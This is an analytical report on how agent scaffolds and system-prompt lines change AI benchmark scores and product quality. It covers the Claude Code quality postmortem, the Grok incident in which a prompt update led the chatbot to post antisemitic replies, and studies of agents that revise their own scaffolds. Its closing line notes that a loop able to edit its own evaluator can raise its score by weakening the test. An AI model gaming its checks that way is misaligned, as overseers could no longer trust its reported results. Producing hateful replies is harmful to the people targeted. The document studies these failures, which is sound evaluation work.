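| Benchmark and model | Lowest and highest score | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, GPT-5 | 12%, 46% | 34 | 1.83 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34%, 68% | 34 | 1.42 |
| GAIA Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 | 56%, 84% | 28 | 1.42 |
| GAIA Level 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69%, 86% | 17 | 1.00 |
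| SWE-Bench Pro V2, Inkling | 84.1%, 91.6% | 7.5 | 0.72 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 | 96.0%, 97.7% | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| Terminal-Bench Pro, MiniMax M2.5 | 38%, 46% | 8 | 0.33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3 | 95.6%, 96.6% | about 1 | 0.27 |
| Terminal-Bench Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48%, 50% | 2 | 0.08 |

*How capable the model is* seems to matter mainly because capable models score close to the maximum. Inkling's gap is more than four times Kimi's in points but only slightly larger in log odds. On GAIA's easier questions, excluding attempts that hit the software fault, the gap shrank with capability, from 25 points for Claude Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions it did not, with gaps of 26, 22 and 28 points. A capable model can therefore still depend heavily on its scaffold when the task is hard enough.

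*The number of tasks* explains some of the small results better than the large ones. On 50 tasks, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points if one ignores the pairing, so Vats and Golev could easily have missed a real effect of 10 points. But a gap of 34 points is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps on SWE-bench Verified Mini, even allowing for Zhang and colleagues' selection of striking examples.

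The kind of task can't be the whole explanation either. Agents repair software in real repositories in both SWE-bench Verified Mini and SWE-Bench Pro V2, yet the two benchmarks have some of the largest and smallest gaps in the table. Their models and scaffolds also differ, and either could be responsible.

*Differences between the scaffolds* look more important, but it depends on the difference. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard usually compares a general scaffold with one made for the benchmark, while Dan and colleagues used three scaffolds suited to coding. Those three have quite different tools, but a capable model can do without the special ones because it can read, search and edit files from a command line. It has no comparable way to recover reasoning that a scaffold has deleted, as one did on ARC-AGI-3. A missing feature probably matters most when the model can't replace it.

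*Outright failure of the scaffold* can produce large gaps that have little to do with its design. Dan and colleagues found that Pi and OpenCode would not install on some of the benchmark's system images and fixed this before the test. Otherwise, every affected task would have counted against those scaffolds. In 13 attempts, Pi or OpenCode still led an agent to rebuild part of a program with a version of Node (software that runs JavaScript) that the grader didn't use. The grader then crashed, and the attempts counted as failures. On GAIA, changing how a single software fault was treated moved Opus's gap from 14 to 28 points on Level 2 and from 13 to 3 on Level 1.

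Something similar could explain why GPT-5 solved only 12% of the repair tasks with the general-purpose scaffold. Checking this would require reading the logs and counting how often the agent wrote a wrong repair and how often the scaffold stopped it from submitting a usable one. If most failures were blocked submissions, fixing one fault might remove most of the gap.

### Equal scores on different tasks

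A model can also get nearly the same score with two scaffolds but solve different tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 95.6% with mini-swe-agent and 96.6% with Pi, a difference of six tasks. But it solved 15 tasks only with mini-swe-agent and 21 only with Pi, so the outcome differed on 36. Inkling's totals with mini-swe-agent and OpenCode differed by 11 tasks, but its outcomes differed on 57. Some of these differences are run-to-run variation, since Dan and colleagues counted only one attempt per task for each combination.

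Hardy and colleagues found signs of the same pattern on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models, but they could not tell whether the scaffold or the model mattered more for overall scores.

Scaffolds can also differ in which kinds of task they handle well. In Vats and Golev's tests, OpenCode and OpenHands tied on overall score with each model. But OpenHands succeeded in 69% of attempts to write a new program, compared with 38% for OpenCode, while OpenCode succeeded in 75% of attempts to fix bugs, compared with 62% for OpenHands. Each percentage comes from only 16 attempts, so these differences may not hold up in a larger test. If they do, a team that mostly writes new programs would do better with OpenHands, despite the tied overall scores.

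## Deployed products changed by a few lines of system prompt

The provider of a commercial agent chooses most of its scaffold and can change it overnight without changing the model. Anthropic made three such changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, in the spring of 2026, and customers complained that the product had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, is a postmortem of all three.

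| Change | Start | End | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort as the default | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of old reasoning in resumed sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes reached different users at different times. Someone who always chose high effort and never resumed an old session would have noticed nothing before 16 April. Someone who kept the default and often resumed old sessions had one problem from 4 March, two from 26 March and none from 10 April until the length limit took effect on 16 April. Together, the complaints looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback.

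Outside evidence was no clearer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files, in which Claude increasingly edited code before studying it. But according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, she dated the decline in reasoning to the start of the year, two months before the first of the three changes. If she was right, the postmortem can't explain the whole decline. Other users pointed to falling benchmark results, but the researcher Paul Calcraft replied that these came from different sets of tests and showed only limited differences where the tests overlapped.

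Anthropic's own tests of the first change showed slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits. Anthropic judged that customers would accept the tradeoff, but many did not. InfoQ is therefore wrong to conclude that internal testing missed all three problems. The tests missed only the other two, for different reasons.

### How two experiments hid a bug

Claude Code normally retains the model's reasoning, the setting that made such a difference on ARC-AGI-3. It also caches the processed text of a session, but the cache empties after a period of inactivity, so the model has to process the whole session again when a customer returns after more than an hour. Anthropic wanted to make that one request cheaper by deleting old reasoning from it, but a bug made the software repeat the deletion at every later turn and keep only the latest block of reasoning.

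Suppose a programmer comes back from a long lunch and asks the model to repair some code. The model works out that a function has to keep its odd name because another program calls it. A few turns later, the model can still see its edits but not that reasoning, so it may rename the function. If the programmer sends a message while the model is using a tool, the model loses even the reasoning behind its current step. Deleting the reasoning also caused repeated cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

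The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by staff. A test that opens a new session and finishes within the hour can't trigger the bug. When Anthropic staff tried to reproduce the complaints, two unrelated experiments interfered. One involved message queuing on the server and ran only for staff. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so testers who switched to the public version still didn't see it. Anthropic doesn't explain how either experiment interfered.

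This is an interaction, because the faulty code did harm only in some configurations, and the testers mostly had the others. The case also shows that changes people assume to be neutral may not be. Techzine reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had argued before the postmortem that making the model's thinking less visible does not affect how the model works. That may be true of the change he had in mind, but at least one change to the display did alter what the model could read.

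Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Resumed sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, are routine for some customers. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on the postmortem, Willison (2026) counted 11 sessions he had left open and estimated that he did more of his prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

### The length limit and what staff had tested

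Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic saw no regression in several weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

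Part of that testing became public by accident. On 31 March, Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that a routine update had exposed Claude Code's source code. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), a blog post from the next day, found that the version for Anthropic's employees already had the limits of 25 and 100 words, while the customers' version only asked the model to be extra concise. *Design Patterns, Tradeoffs, and Clever Tricks*, an unofficial guide to the code, quotes a comment in which the developers put the limits' saving at about 1.2% of output tokens compared with "be concise", and explain that only staff would get the limits at first so that Anthropic could measure the effect on quality.

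So Anthropic staged the release, and staff used the line for at least 16 days before customers got it. But the staff had a different prompt, which, according to *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source*, also told the model to run tests before reporting that work was complete and to point out bugs next to the ones it was fixing. On larger jobs, a second agent had to try to break the result. If the limit made the model check its work less carefully, these instructions could have made up for it, but customers did not have them. The prompts may have changed again by 16 April, and the formal evaluations may have used the customers' version. Still, weeks of satisfied use by staff were mainly evidence about the staff's configuration.

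Anthropic doesn't explain how the line did harm. The text between tool calls may serve as notes, which stay in the context and guide later steps. Qi and colleagues found that even constraints a model already satisfied could make it fail at the task, which also makes some loss of performance plausible. But the model can still reason at length in private, where the limit doesn't obviously apply.

### Removing one line at a time

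During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each, which it calls ablation, and this time used a broader set of evaluations. A 40-line prompt would need 41 versions, the full one and one without each line, which is few enough to test. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% worse with the length limit, and Anthropic removed it in the 20 April release.

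This procedure measures each line's effect when all the others are present, so it can miss lines that duplicate one another. If two lines are both instructions to be brief and either is enough to make the model terse, removing only one changes nothing, and both look harmless. Finding such a pair requires removing both lines at once, and a 40-line prompt has 780 pairs to test.

It also can't show which other lines a harmful line depends on. Anthropic writes that the limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", but doesn't name those changes. Supporting that claim would also require testing the limit without them and finding less harm, and the postmortem gives no such result. The right remedy depends on why the earlier tests found nothing. Their tasks may have been too narrow, in which case a broader suite would help. Or the tests may have run before the other changes were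 in place, in which case even a broader suite could have missed the harm, and the final prompt needs to be tested as a whole.

### How much a drop of 3% can show

Anthropic doesn't say whether 3% means percentage points or a share of the score. If the agent passed 60% of the tasks without the line, a fall of 3 points would leave 57%, whereas a relative fall of 3% would leave 58.2%. On 500 tasks, the agent would lose 15 tasks in the first case and nine in the second. Anthropic also doesn't report a confidence interval or the number of tasks or runs.

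Two months earlier, Anthropic's own *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) had warned about differences of this size, recommending scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on public leaderboards unless the test conditions match. Anthropic's researchers ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on a set of command-line tasks and changed only the computing resources, such as memory. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limits than with the tightest ones. A company running its own ablation can keep these resources constant, which should remove most of the problem, though the researchers also had the impression that pass rates vary with the time of day.

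Random variation between runs could also explain the drops Anthropic reported. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points for single runs of unchanged agents, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2 points. With that error, a line with no effect would appear to lower the score by 3 points or more in about 7% of comparisons, and would do so for two models at once in fewer than one case in 200 if their random variation is independent. Over 20 evaluations, the chance of at least one such double drop rises to about 9%. If Anthropic also tried 30 different lines on each evaluation, at least one false alarm becomes likely. If it averaged enough runs to bring the standard error down to 1 point, the same double drop would be very hard to explain by chance. Anthropic has not published how many evaluations, lines and runs it used, so readers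 cannot tell whether chance is a plausible explanation.

Anthropic mentions a drop on only one evaluation, so the average loss over the whole suite may have been far below 3%. Perhaps the line hurt one kind of work that the earlier suite had left out, or perhaps the drop was just the worst of many results by chance. Running both prompts on new tasks of the same kind would help show which. In *Opus 4.7 postmortem*, arknill writes that the line degraded coding quality by 3%, and InfoQ calls it a 3% quality drop, but both are generalizing from one evaluation to the whole product.

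These doubts don't make the removal a mistake. Anthropic had customer complaints, a suspicious result for two models and a line whose only known benefit was that it saved about 1% of tokens, so it had little to lose by deleting the line. A developer can reasonably demand less evidence for undoing a recent revision than for making one. The doubts don't affect the account of the caching bug, which rests on a fault in the code with a known mechanism, but they weaken any claim about how much the length limit hurt customers. The limit also can't have caused any complaint made before 16 April, and most of the controversy had taken place by then.

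Customers couldn't easily measure the line's effect. It was added on the day Opus 4.7 was released, so anyone who switched to the new model and compared results from before and after couldn't separate the effects of the two changes. According to arknill, the public list of changes to Claude Code included neither the line's addition nor its removal. InfoQ reports that one user found instructions for brevity still in the prompt after 20 April and got better results with a script that counteracted them. InfoQ takes this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is weak evidence because it is one user's impression and the script also targeted several other habits. The customers' prompt had asked for concision before the limit was added, so the remaining instructions don't necessarily mean that Anthropic had failed to remove the limit.

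### The controls Anthropic adopted

Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the line-by-line ablations. More of its staff would use the exact version that customers get. Instructions meant for one model would apply only to that model, unlike in April, when a line written for Opus 4.7 also reached Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence would run for some time before wider release (a "soak period") and then roll out to customers gradually.

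If Anthropic rolls out a new prompt gradually, starting with a random 5% of customers, it can compare them with the rest over the same days, which a release to everyone doesn't allow. Another bug or a new default would affect both groups alike, so the three overlapping changes of the spring would have been easier to separate this way. The comparison still needs a good measure of quality, and detecting a loss of a few percent can take thousands of observations.

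By July, some of these controls were in place. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar explains that a designated owner must approve changes to the system prompt, and Cat Wu says that each model now has its own prompt. The team was also turning complaints into tests, such as one that checks whether Claude stops after two of five parts to ask if it should continue. Wu said that the team could not be completely confident that a prompt change was an improvement, and that the tests did not cover everything. New features still went to staff first, and were released only if enough staff kept using them regularly. Continued use is a sensible test of whether people like a feature, but a poor test for a slight loss of accuracy, because users may not leave over it.

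Anthropic made a much larger revision the same month. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company had removed more than 80% of the system prompt for its most capable models, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Anthropic had good reason to try this, because staff had read transcripts in which one request contained both an instruction to document code as appropriate and another to add no comments, and the model had to work out how to reconcile them. But Anthropic had the same kind of evidence for the length limit before 16 April. Such evidence is only as good as the evaluations, which had presumably become broader by July. Testing many deletions at once also measures only their combined effect, so Anthropic may have removed a useful line along with several harmful ones. Anthropic could show that the new controls work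 by publishing how many harmful changes they have stopped and how many still reached customers, but the July article contains neither number.

### Grok and eleven old instructions

The effect of a few lines is sometimes easy to see. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (Engadget, 2025) describes how, on 8 July 2025, it produced antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that an update had added outdated instructions to the prompt. Engadget quotes xAI's explanation at length, and *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces it in full. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

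The update added eleven instructions, and xAI blamed three of them:

- to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- to reply like a human, keep it engaging and not repeat what the post already contains

The second and third instructions would be unremarkable in most products, but their effect depends on what the user has written. Matching the tone of a friendly thread produces a friendly reply, whereas in a thread full of hatred, according to xAI, the same instruction led Grok to prioritize staying consistent with the earlier posts over refusing. A test made up of ordinary questions would not reveal this.

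xAI says that it found the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments" but gives no results, so it is unclear what role each line played. Suppose that the offensive replies required all three. Removing any one would then have stopped them, and a line-by-line ablation would have identified each line correctly. If any one of the three had been sufficient, removing them singly would have changed nothing, and xAI would have had to add them one at a time to a clean prompt. The two cases call for different precautions, because in the second a developer who deletes two of the lines has not solved the problem.

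Before xAI releases a new model as Grok on X, it normally tests the model alone and then the complete bot, including its special system prompt and handling of different kinds of users. In its statement, xAI didn't say whether the update of 7 July went through these tests. Other code had unintentionally added the old instructions, so xAI may have tested a prompt other than the one in use, much as Anthropic's staff had tested the length limit under a different prompt. Afterwards, xAI deleted the instructions, replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the replies, and announced additional monitoring and checks before release. The replayed threads are good regression tests for this failure, but they can't show whether the bot will fail in other ways.

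The three lines may not be the full explanation. Engadget notes that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting from users, which is hard to explain as copying their tone. In its first statement, made on the day of the incident and quoted by CBS News, xAI mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved", but it later said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Grok's published prompt also contained an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Willison (2025) pointed out this line before xAI blamed different ones. If it was still active on 8 July, it could have strengthened their effect, but xAI doesn't discuss it in its later statement.

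Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objected that a small change to the system prompt could not push other companies' models into such behaviour. Willison adds that even if the prompt did set it off, that would suggest xAI's approach to safety is much looser than other companies'. Bicking's claim about other models is an assertion, and xAI's ablations do not test it, because removing lines from Grok's prompt shows only what those lines did to Grok. To find out how much of the behaviour was due to the model, someone would have to give the same eleven instructions and the same threads to several models and compare their replies.

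## Agents that revise their own scaffolds

Engineers at Anthropic and xAI found harmful instructions by removing lines and rerunning their tests. An agent can do the same to its own scaffold and try many more revisions than a team of people could, so its rule for deciding which revisions to keep matters a lot.

### One round of the loop

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had three models revise the scaffolds they worked in. The starting scaffold was minimal, with a short system prompt, tools for handling files and running commands, and a few standing instructions. A model could rewrite the instructions, add tools or set limits, but it could not change its own weights or the grader. One round works like this:

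1. The agent attempts every task in two fixed sets, twice each.
2. The software groups the failures from the first set by what the grader rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general habit lay behind it. Two timeouts with different causes go into different groups.
3. The same model, now acting as the *proposer*, reads a summary of these groups and writes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. It never sees any records from the second set.
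4. The agent attempts both sets again with each edit separately.
5. The software accepts or rejects each edit by a fixed rule.

Let P₁(h) and P₂(h) be the number of passes with scaffold h on the two sets. An edit that turns h into h′ survives only if

P₁(h′) ≥ P₁(h) and P₂(h′) ≥ P₂(h), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the model MiniMax M2.5 initially passed 37 of 86 attempts on the first set and 17 of 42 on the second. An edit that raised the first score to 40 but lowered the second to 16 would break the rule, even though the total rises by two. An edit that left the first score at 37 and raised the second to 18 would satisfy it.

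One of MiniMax's accepted edits changed the scaffold's opening instruction. The original instruction was to inspect the workspace and find the smallest relevant thing to edit. The new one was to identify the required output first, create an early version and then improve it. With the original scaffold, an agent asked to count the tokens in a dataset and write the answer to a file explored the data at length and stopped without writing the file. With the revised scaffold, the agent found the relevant part of the dataset, computed the count, wrote the file and read it back. The revised scaffold also included a warning to change course after 50 tool calls, so we can't tell from this example which edit helped.

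A third surviving edit adds instructions for labeling images in tool calls, although Zhang and colleagues had excluded the tasks that need images. It may have prevented a real error, or it may have survived by luck. An edit with no effect has a slightly better than even chance of not scoring lower on each set, so it passes the rule a little more than one time in four. More attempts per task would catch more of the harmful edits but would hardly change how often an edit with no effect passes. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) uses a stricter rule for a similar loop, requiring the validation score to rise by more than 0.05 and letting at most one update pass in each round. This rule blocks more useless edits but also blocks small real gains.

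When several compatible edits pass in the same round, the software merges them. The published procedure has no step that could reject the merged scaffold. The next round scores it only to set the new baseline. If two edits help separately but hurt together, like the instructions in a sign flip, the score falls and later edits are compared against a lower baseline.

### What the reported gains establish

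The table shows percentage pass rates before and after evolution, over both sets of tasks and two attempts per task. SWE-bench Verified tasks are software repairs, and AppWorld tasks are errands in simulated apps, such as those for payments and music.

| Benchmark | Tasks | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 18.0 → 36.7 | 46.1 → 57.0 |
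| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 52.0 → 55.5 |
| AppWorld | 180 | 48.6 → 58.9 | 22.5 → 52.2 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

All nine final scaffolds also improved on each set separately. Zhang and colleagues call the second set "held-out" because the proposer never sees its records, but the acceptance rule uses scores on it in every round, so no unused tasks remain for a final score. The rule also makes improvement on both sets likely, because it discards every edit that scores lower on either. The smallest gain, for GLM-5 on the second set of software repairs, was one more successful attempt out of 66.

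The rise from 44% to 85% can't be explained by chance. Two new rules in GLM-5's final AppWorld scaffold require the agent to fetch every page of records before changing anything, and to leave the answer empty when a task only calls for an action. In one payment task, the original agent read only the first page of transactions and added an unnecessary text answer. The revised agent read all the pages, changed all 12 records and left the answer empty. Reading every page would help in most software that splits its records into pages, but the empty answer may only be a convention of this benchmark. If so, part of the gain resembles the grading artefacts in tests of prompt formats.

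### The same budget spent on more attempts

A loop that tries five scaffolds also attempts every task five times. An agent with an even chance of solving each task on each attempt will solve 97% of tasks at least once in five independent attempts, without any change to its scaffold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, objected that earlier studies had not given the unchanged scaffold the same number of attempts. Those studies had also searched for scaffolds using test results from the benchmark that supplied the final score, so a scaffold could gain from hints that suit only those tasks. *ModularRSI* (2026), which proposes a rival method, classes all ten earlier methods it lists, including Self-Harness, as using benchmark data.

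Wang and colleagues ran an existing evolution method on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. They switched off a component that searches outside sources for ready-made scaffolds for the benchmark. Every method got five attempts per task, and the results are averages of two runs. The first column shows results when the agent had to judge its own work. The second shows results when it learned whether each attempt had passed the task's tests, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

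| Method | No test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One scaffold evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A scaffold evolved for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without test results, evolving a shared scaffold did slightly worse than leaving it alone, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With test results, independent attempts scored 82.0%, which Wang and colleagues contrast with 69.7% for the evolved scaffold in one attempt. This exaggerates the gap, because the 82.0% counts success in any of five attempts. The matching figure for evolution is 79.0%. The remaining difference comes entirely from GPT-5.4 mini, and the two methods are about level for the two stronger models together. Evolution still shows no advantage, even though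 the budget counts only attempts at tasks and seems to leave out the calls that read the logs and write the edits.

Comparing methods at equal cost on one benchmark is right for a claim about that benchmark, but it leaves out the main attraction of a better scaffold, which is that it needs evolving only once. Making five attempts costs five times as much on every future task, and outside a benchmark there is often no test to pick the right one. The scaffold has this advantage only if its improvement carries over to new tasks, so Wang and colleagues also evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose among them on 10 others and scored the winner on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

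They attribute this to severe overfitting, but the results don't support a claim that strong. If single runs vary as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found in software repair, the average change has a standard error of about 3 points, so the test could have missed a real gain of 5 points. Ten tasks are also very few for choosing between scaffolds. At least for these models and this method, the result rules out a gain close to the 19 points that Qwen3.5 achieved in *Self-Harness*, but not a modest improvement.

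### What the proposer sees

How much of a validation gain survives on new tasks depends partly on how much the proposer knows about the validation tasks. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VHarness-SRSI*, measured this in agents that answer questions about videos. Claude Opus 5 wrote the edits, and a small model with fixed weights answered the questions. They divide the score of a scaffold H on the validation questions into three parts:

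V(H) = μ(H) + S(H) + e(H),

where μ(H) is its accuracy on new questions, S(H) is a fit that helps only on the validation questions, and e(H) is chance. The loop observes V and wants to raise μ.

In an experiment on the LongVideoBench benchmark, the loop stayed the same and only the proposer's feedback changed. Some proposers saw only whether each answer was right and counts of things like video frames and tool calls. Others also saw the questions, the answer options and the agent's records, and a third group saw the video frames as well. The share of the differences between scaffolds' validation scores that carried over to new questions was 54% with the least feedback, 35% with the middle level and 30% with the most. Chance accounted for about 15% at each level, and the remaining share, due to fitting the particular validation questions, grew from 31% with the least feedback to 56% with the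 most. If one evolved scaffold leads another by 10 points on validation, its expected lead on new questions is 5.4 points with the least feedback and 3.0 with the most.

A scaffold can fit particular questions only through what its author knows about them. Suppose the town-hall agent fails its question. A proposer that has read the question can add an instruction to search for architects by the names of their buildings, which fixes this question and perhaps a few like it. If the proposer knows only that the agent failed question 17 after twelve searches, it can't write that instruction. It can still change the number of searches or add a check before the final answer, which affects new questions too. Hiding the questions doesn't remove the fit entirely, since the proposer still uses right-or-wrong results to choose its edits. But the scaffolds from the least informed proposers did at least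 as well on new questions as the others.

The 30% describes differences among evolved scaffolds, so it does not mean that 70% of the total improvement over the starting scaffold disappears. A larger share of that improvement can carry over to new questions. In one run on another benchmark, Video-MME, a proposer with full access raised the validation score from 66.2% to 74.7%, a gain of 8.5 points. On 2,250 new questions, the final scaffold beat the starting one by 5.0 points, about three fifths of that gain.

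Noisy validation scores also make the loop reject good edits. In two runs with the same settings, the proposer tried giving the model more video frames. The change gained ten correct answers on the validation questions in one run and lost ten in the other. The proposer in the second run then recorded in its memory that the frame count was "MINED OUT", and that run's best scaffold never used more than 16 frames. Over 12 runs, accuracy on new questions averaged 67.6% where the frame count grew and 64.9% where it stayed near 16. Among rejected scaffolds that Lin, Dong and colleagues also scored on new questions, 37% were better than the scaffold they had failed to beat, partly because that scaffold's validation score was lucky. The procedure published in *Self-Harness* scores the current scaffold again in each round, which should reduce this problem.

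Lin, Dong and colleagues then built a loop that hides the questions, tests each kind of change several times before abandoning it, develops the promising kinds separately, and combines up to three of them in a factorial design. Across four benchmarks, the average score on held-out questions rose from 54.8 with the original loop to 58.2. But on LongVideoBench the improvement was only 0.7 points, well within the variation between runs, and the gap between validation and held-out scores did not shrink. The information experiment used that benchmark, so hiding the questions may have contributed less to the overall gain than the other changes did.

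### Writing a good edit and making use of it

An agent that improves its own scaffold has to write useful edits and then benefit from them. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently varied the model that proposed edits and the model that solved tasks, using three benchmarks. They scored each task before the proposing model could learn from it, so no edit was tested on a task that had informed it.

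It made little difference which model proposed the scaffold edits. The best and worst of seven proposers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and edits by the small Qwen3.5-9B helped about as much as edits by Claude Opus 4.6. The model solving the tasks mattered much more. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and Opus gained 2.6. Opus already solved 74% of the tasks, so it had less room to improve.

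Weak models often failed to use what the proposer had written. The edits included *skills*, which are saved instructions that the agent has to load before it can read them. Opus loaded at least one in 96% of its attempts and Qwen3-32B in 25%. In one case, Qwen3-32B found the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer command, so the software didn't recognise the request. Even when it loaded a skill, it followed the instructions less closely as it went on. A model acting as judge scored its adherence at 0.52 out of 1 at first and 0.13 by the end, compared with 0.89 and 0.80 for Opus.

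These failures plausibly limit what a weak model can gain, but they don't predict the gains very well. Lin, Wu and colleagues diagnosed them on SkillsBench, where Qwen3-32B gained 5.8 points, the same as Opus. They measure benefit by the best result from three proposers, which inflates all the gains somewhat.

An edit that looks sensible can also make the agent worse. Suppose a proposer notices an agent repeating a failed search and adds code that blocks repeated commands. The code ends the loop, but it also stops the agent from rechecking a page after changing it. Reading the edit won't show how often each case occurs. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, gave large models ten failures from each of three benchmarks, had them write one code patch per benchmark, and ran the patched agents on 1,270 other tasks. Patches from Qwen3.5-397B lowered the success rate by an average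 of 4.3 points, and those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro lowered it by 0.4.

Shao and colleagues trained a much smaller proposer, with 9 billion parameters, by rewarding it for the change in score when the patched agent repeated the whole batch of tasks, including those it had already solved. An agent will solve some failed tasks on a second attempt by luck, so repeating only the failures would make even a useless patch look good. In the test on 1,270 new tasks, the trained proposer's patches raised the success rate by 8.9 points.

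Shao and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't make a model able to turn a few failures into a useful edit. But the large models had to submit their patches untested, while the small one had learned from the results of many patches. The comparison mainly shows the value of running an edit before trusting it, which an acceptance rule also requires. A fairer comparison would let the large models test several patches and keep the best.

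### Where the improvement is real

Agents that revise their own scaffolds seem to make real and sometimes large improvements when the starting scaffold lacks something the tasks require. When the scaffold is already adequate, most of the apparent gains come from repeated attempts or from fitting the scaffold to particular tasks.

The clearest evidence for real improvement comes from *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Nine models each revised a scaffold for the same task-solving model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 160 visible tasks. Huang and colleagues then froze each final version and scored it on 448 held-out tasks. The original scaffold scored 29.7, the best revised one 46.3, and a combination of scaffolds built by people 47.5. Search tasks accounted for about 13 of the 16.6 points gained. The original scaffold offered only a command line and a way to submit answers, and GPT-5.6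 Sol, the most successful of the nine models, added tools for searching the web and cleaning up pages. On office tasks, where the original scaffold had no such obvious gap, GPT-5.6 Sol's version gained 3.2 points.

One should expect smaller gains on ordinary tasks, because Huang and colleagues selected tasks on which better scaffolds tend to score higher. They chose these tasks using scaffolds evolved by four models, three of which then took the top three places. Those three may be the best proposers, but the selection could have favoured them. The choice of proposer also mattered more here than in the tests by Lin, Wu and colleagues, with gains ranging from 6.2 to 16.6 points. Writing a working search tool probably takes more skill than writing a page of advice, but some of that range is chance, since each model had only one run.

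Wang and colleagues also found settings where revision beat their baseline. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, revising the scaffold raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2, a relative gain of about 80% for each. Opus did better on 19 games and worse on four, a split that chance would rarely produce. On five games and simulators from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average gain was 11%, but the evidence is weak because only seven of the ten combinations of task and model improved.

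In both cases, the agent revised its scaffold separately for each game while playing it. It wrote notes and small tools, such as one that compares two successive frames, and was scored on its best result in the run. This shows that an agent can adapt to a long, unfamiliar task, but not that it can produce a scaffold that works on the next task. The baseline for ARC-AGI-3 was a scaffold with its evolving memory switched off. Turning only the memory back on raised Opus's score to 59.3, which accounted for nearly half of the total gain. As with OpenAI's settings for the same games, some of the benefit came from letting the model keep what it had learned.

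Scaffolds for Terminal-Bench need much less repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks their models can solve. But in *Self-Harness*, weaker models, which had often finished without creating the required file, made large gains on an earlier version of the benchmark. Whether a scaffold is adequate therefore depends on the model as well as the tasks.

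A revision can raise the average score while making the agent much worse at one kind of task. When Qwen3.7-Max revised the scaffold for GLM-5.2 in *Evo-Bench*, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9. A non-regression rule applied to each kind of task could have caught this drop if the visible tasks had shown it too. No acceptance rule helps if the loop can edit its own evaluator, because it can then raise its score by weakening the test.

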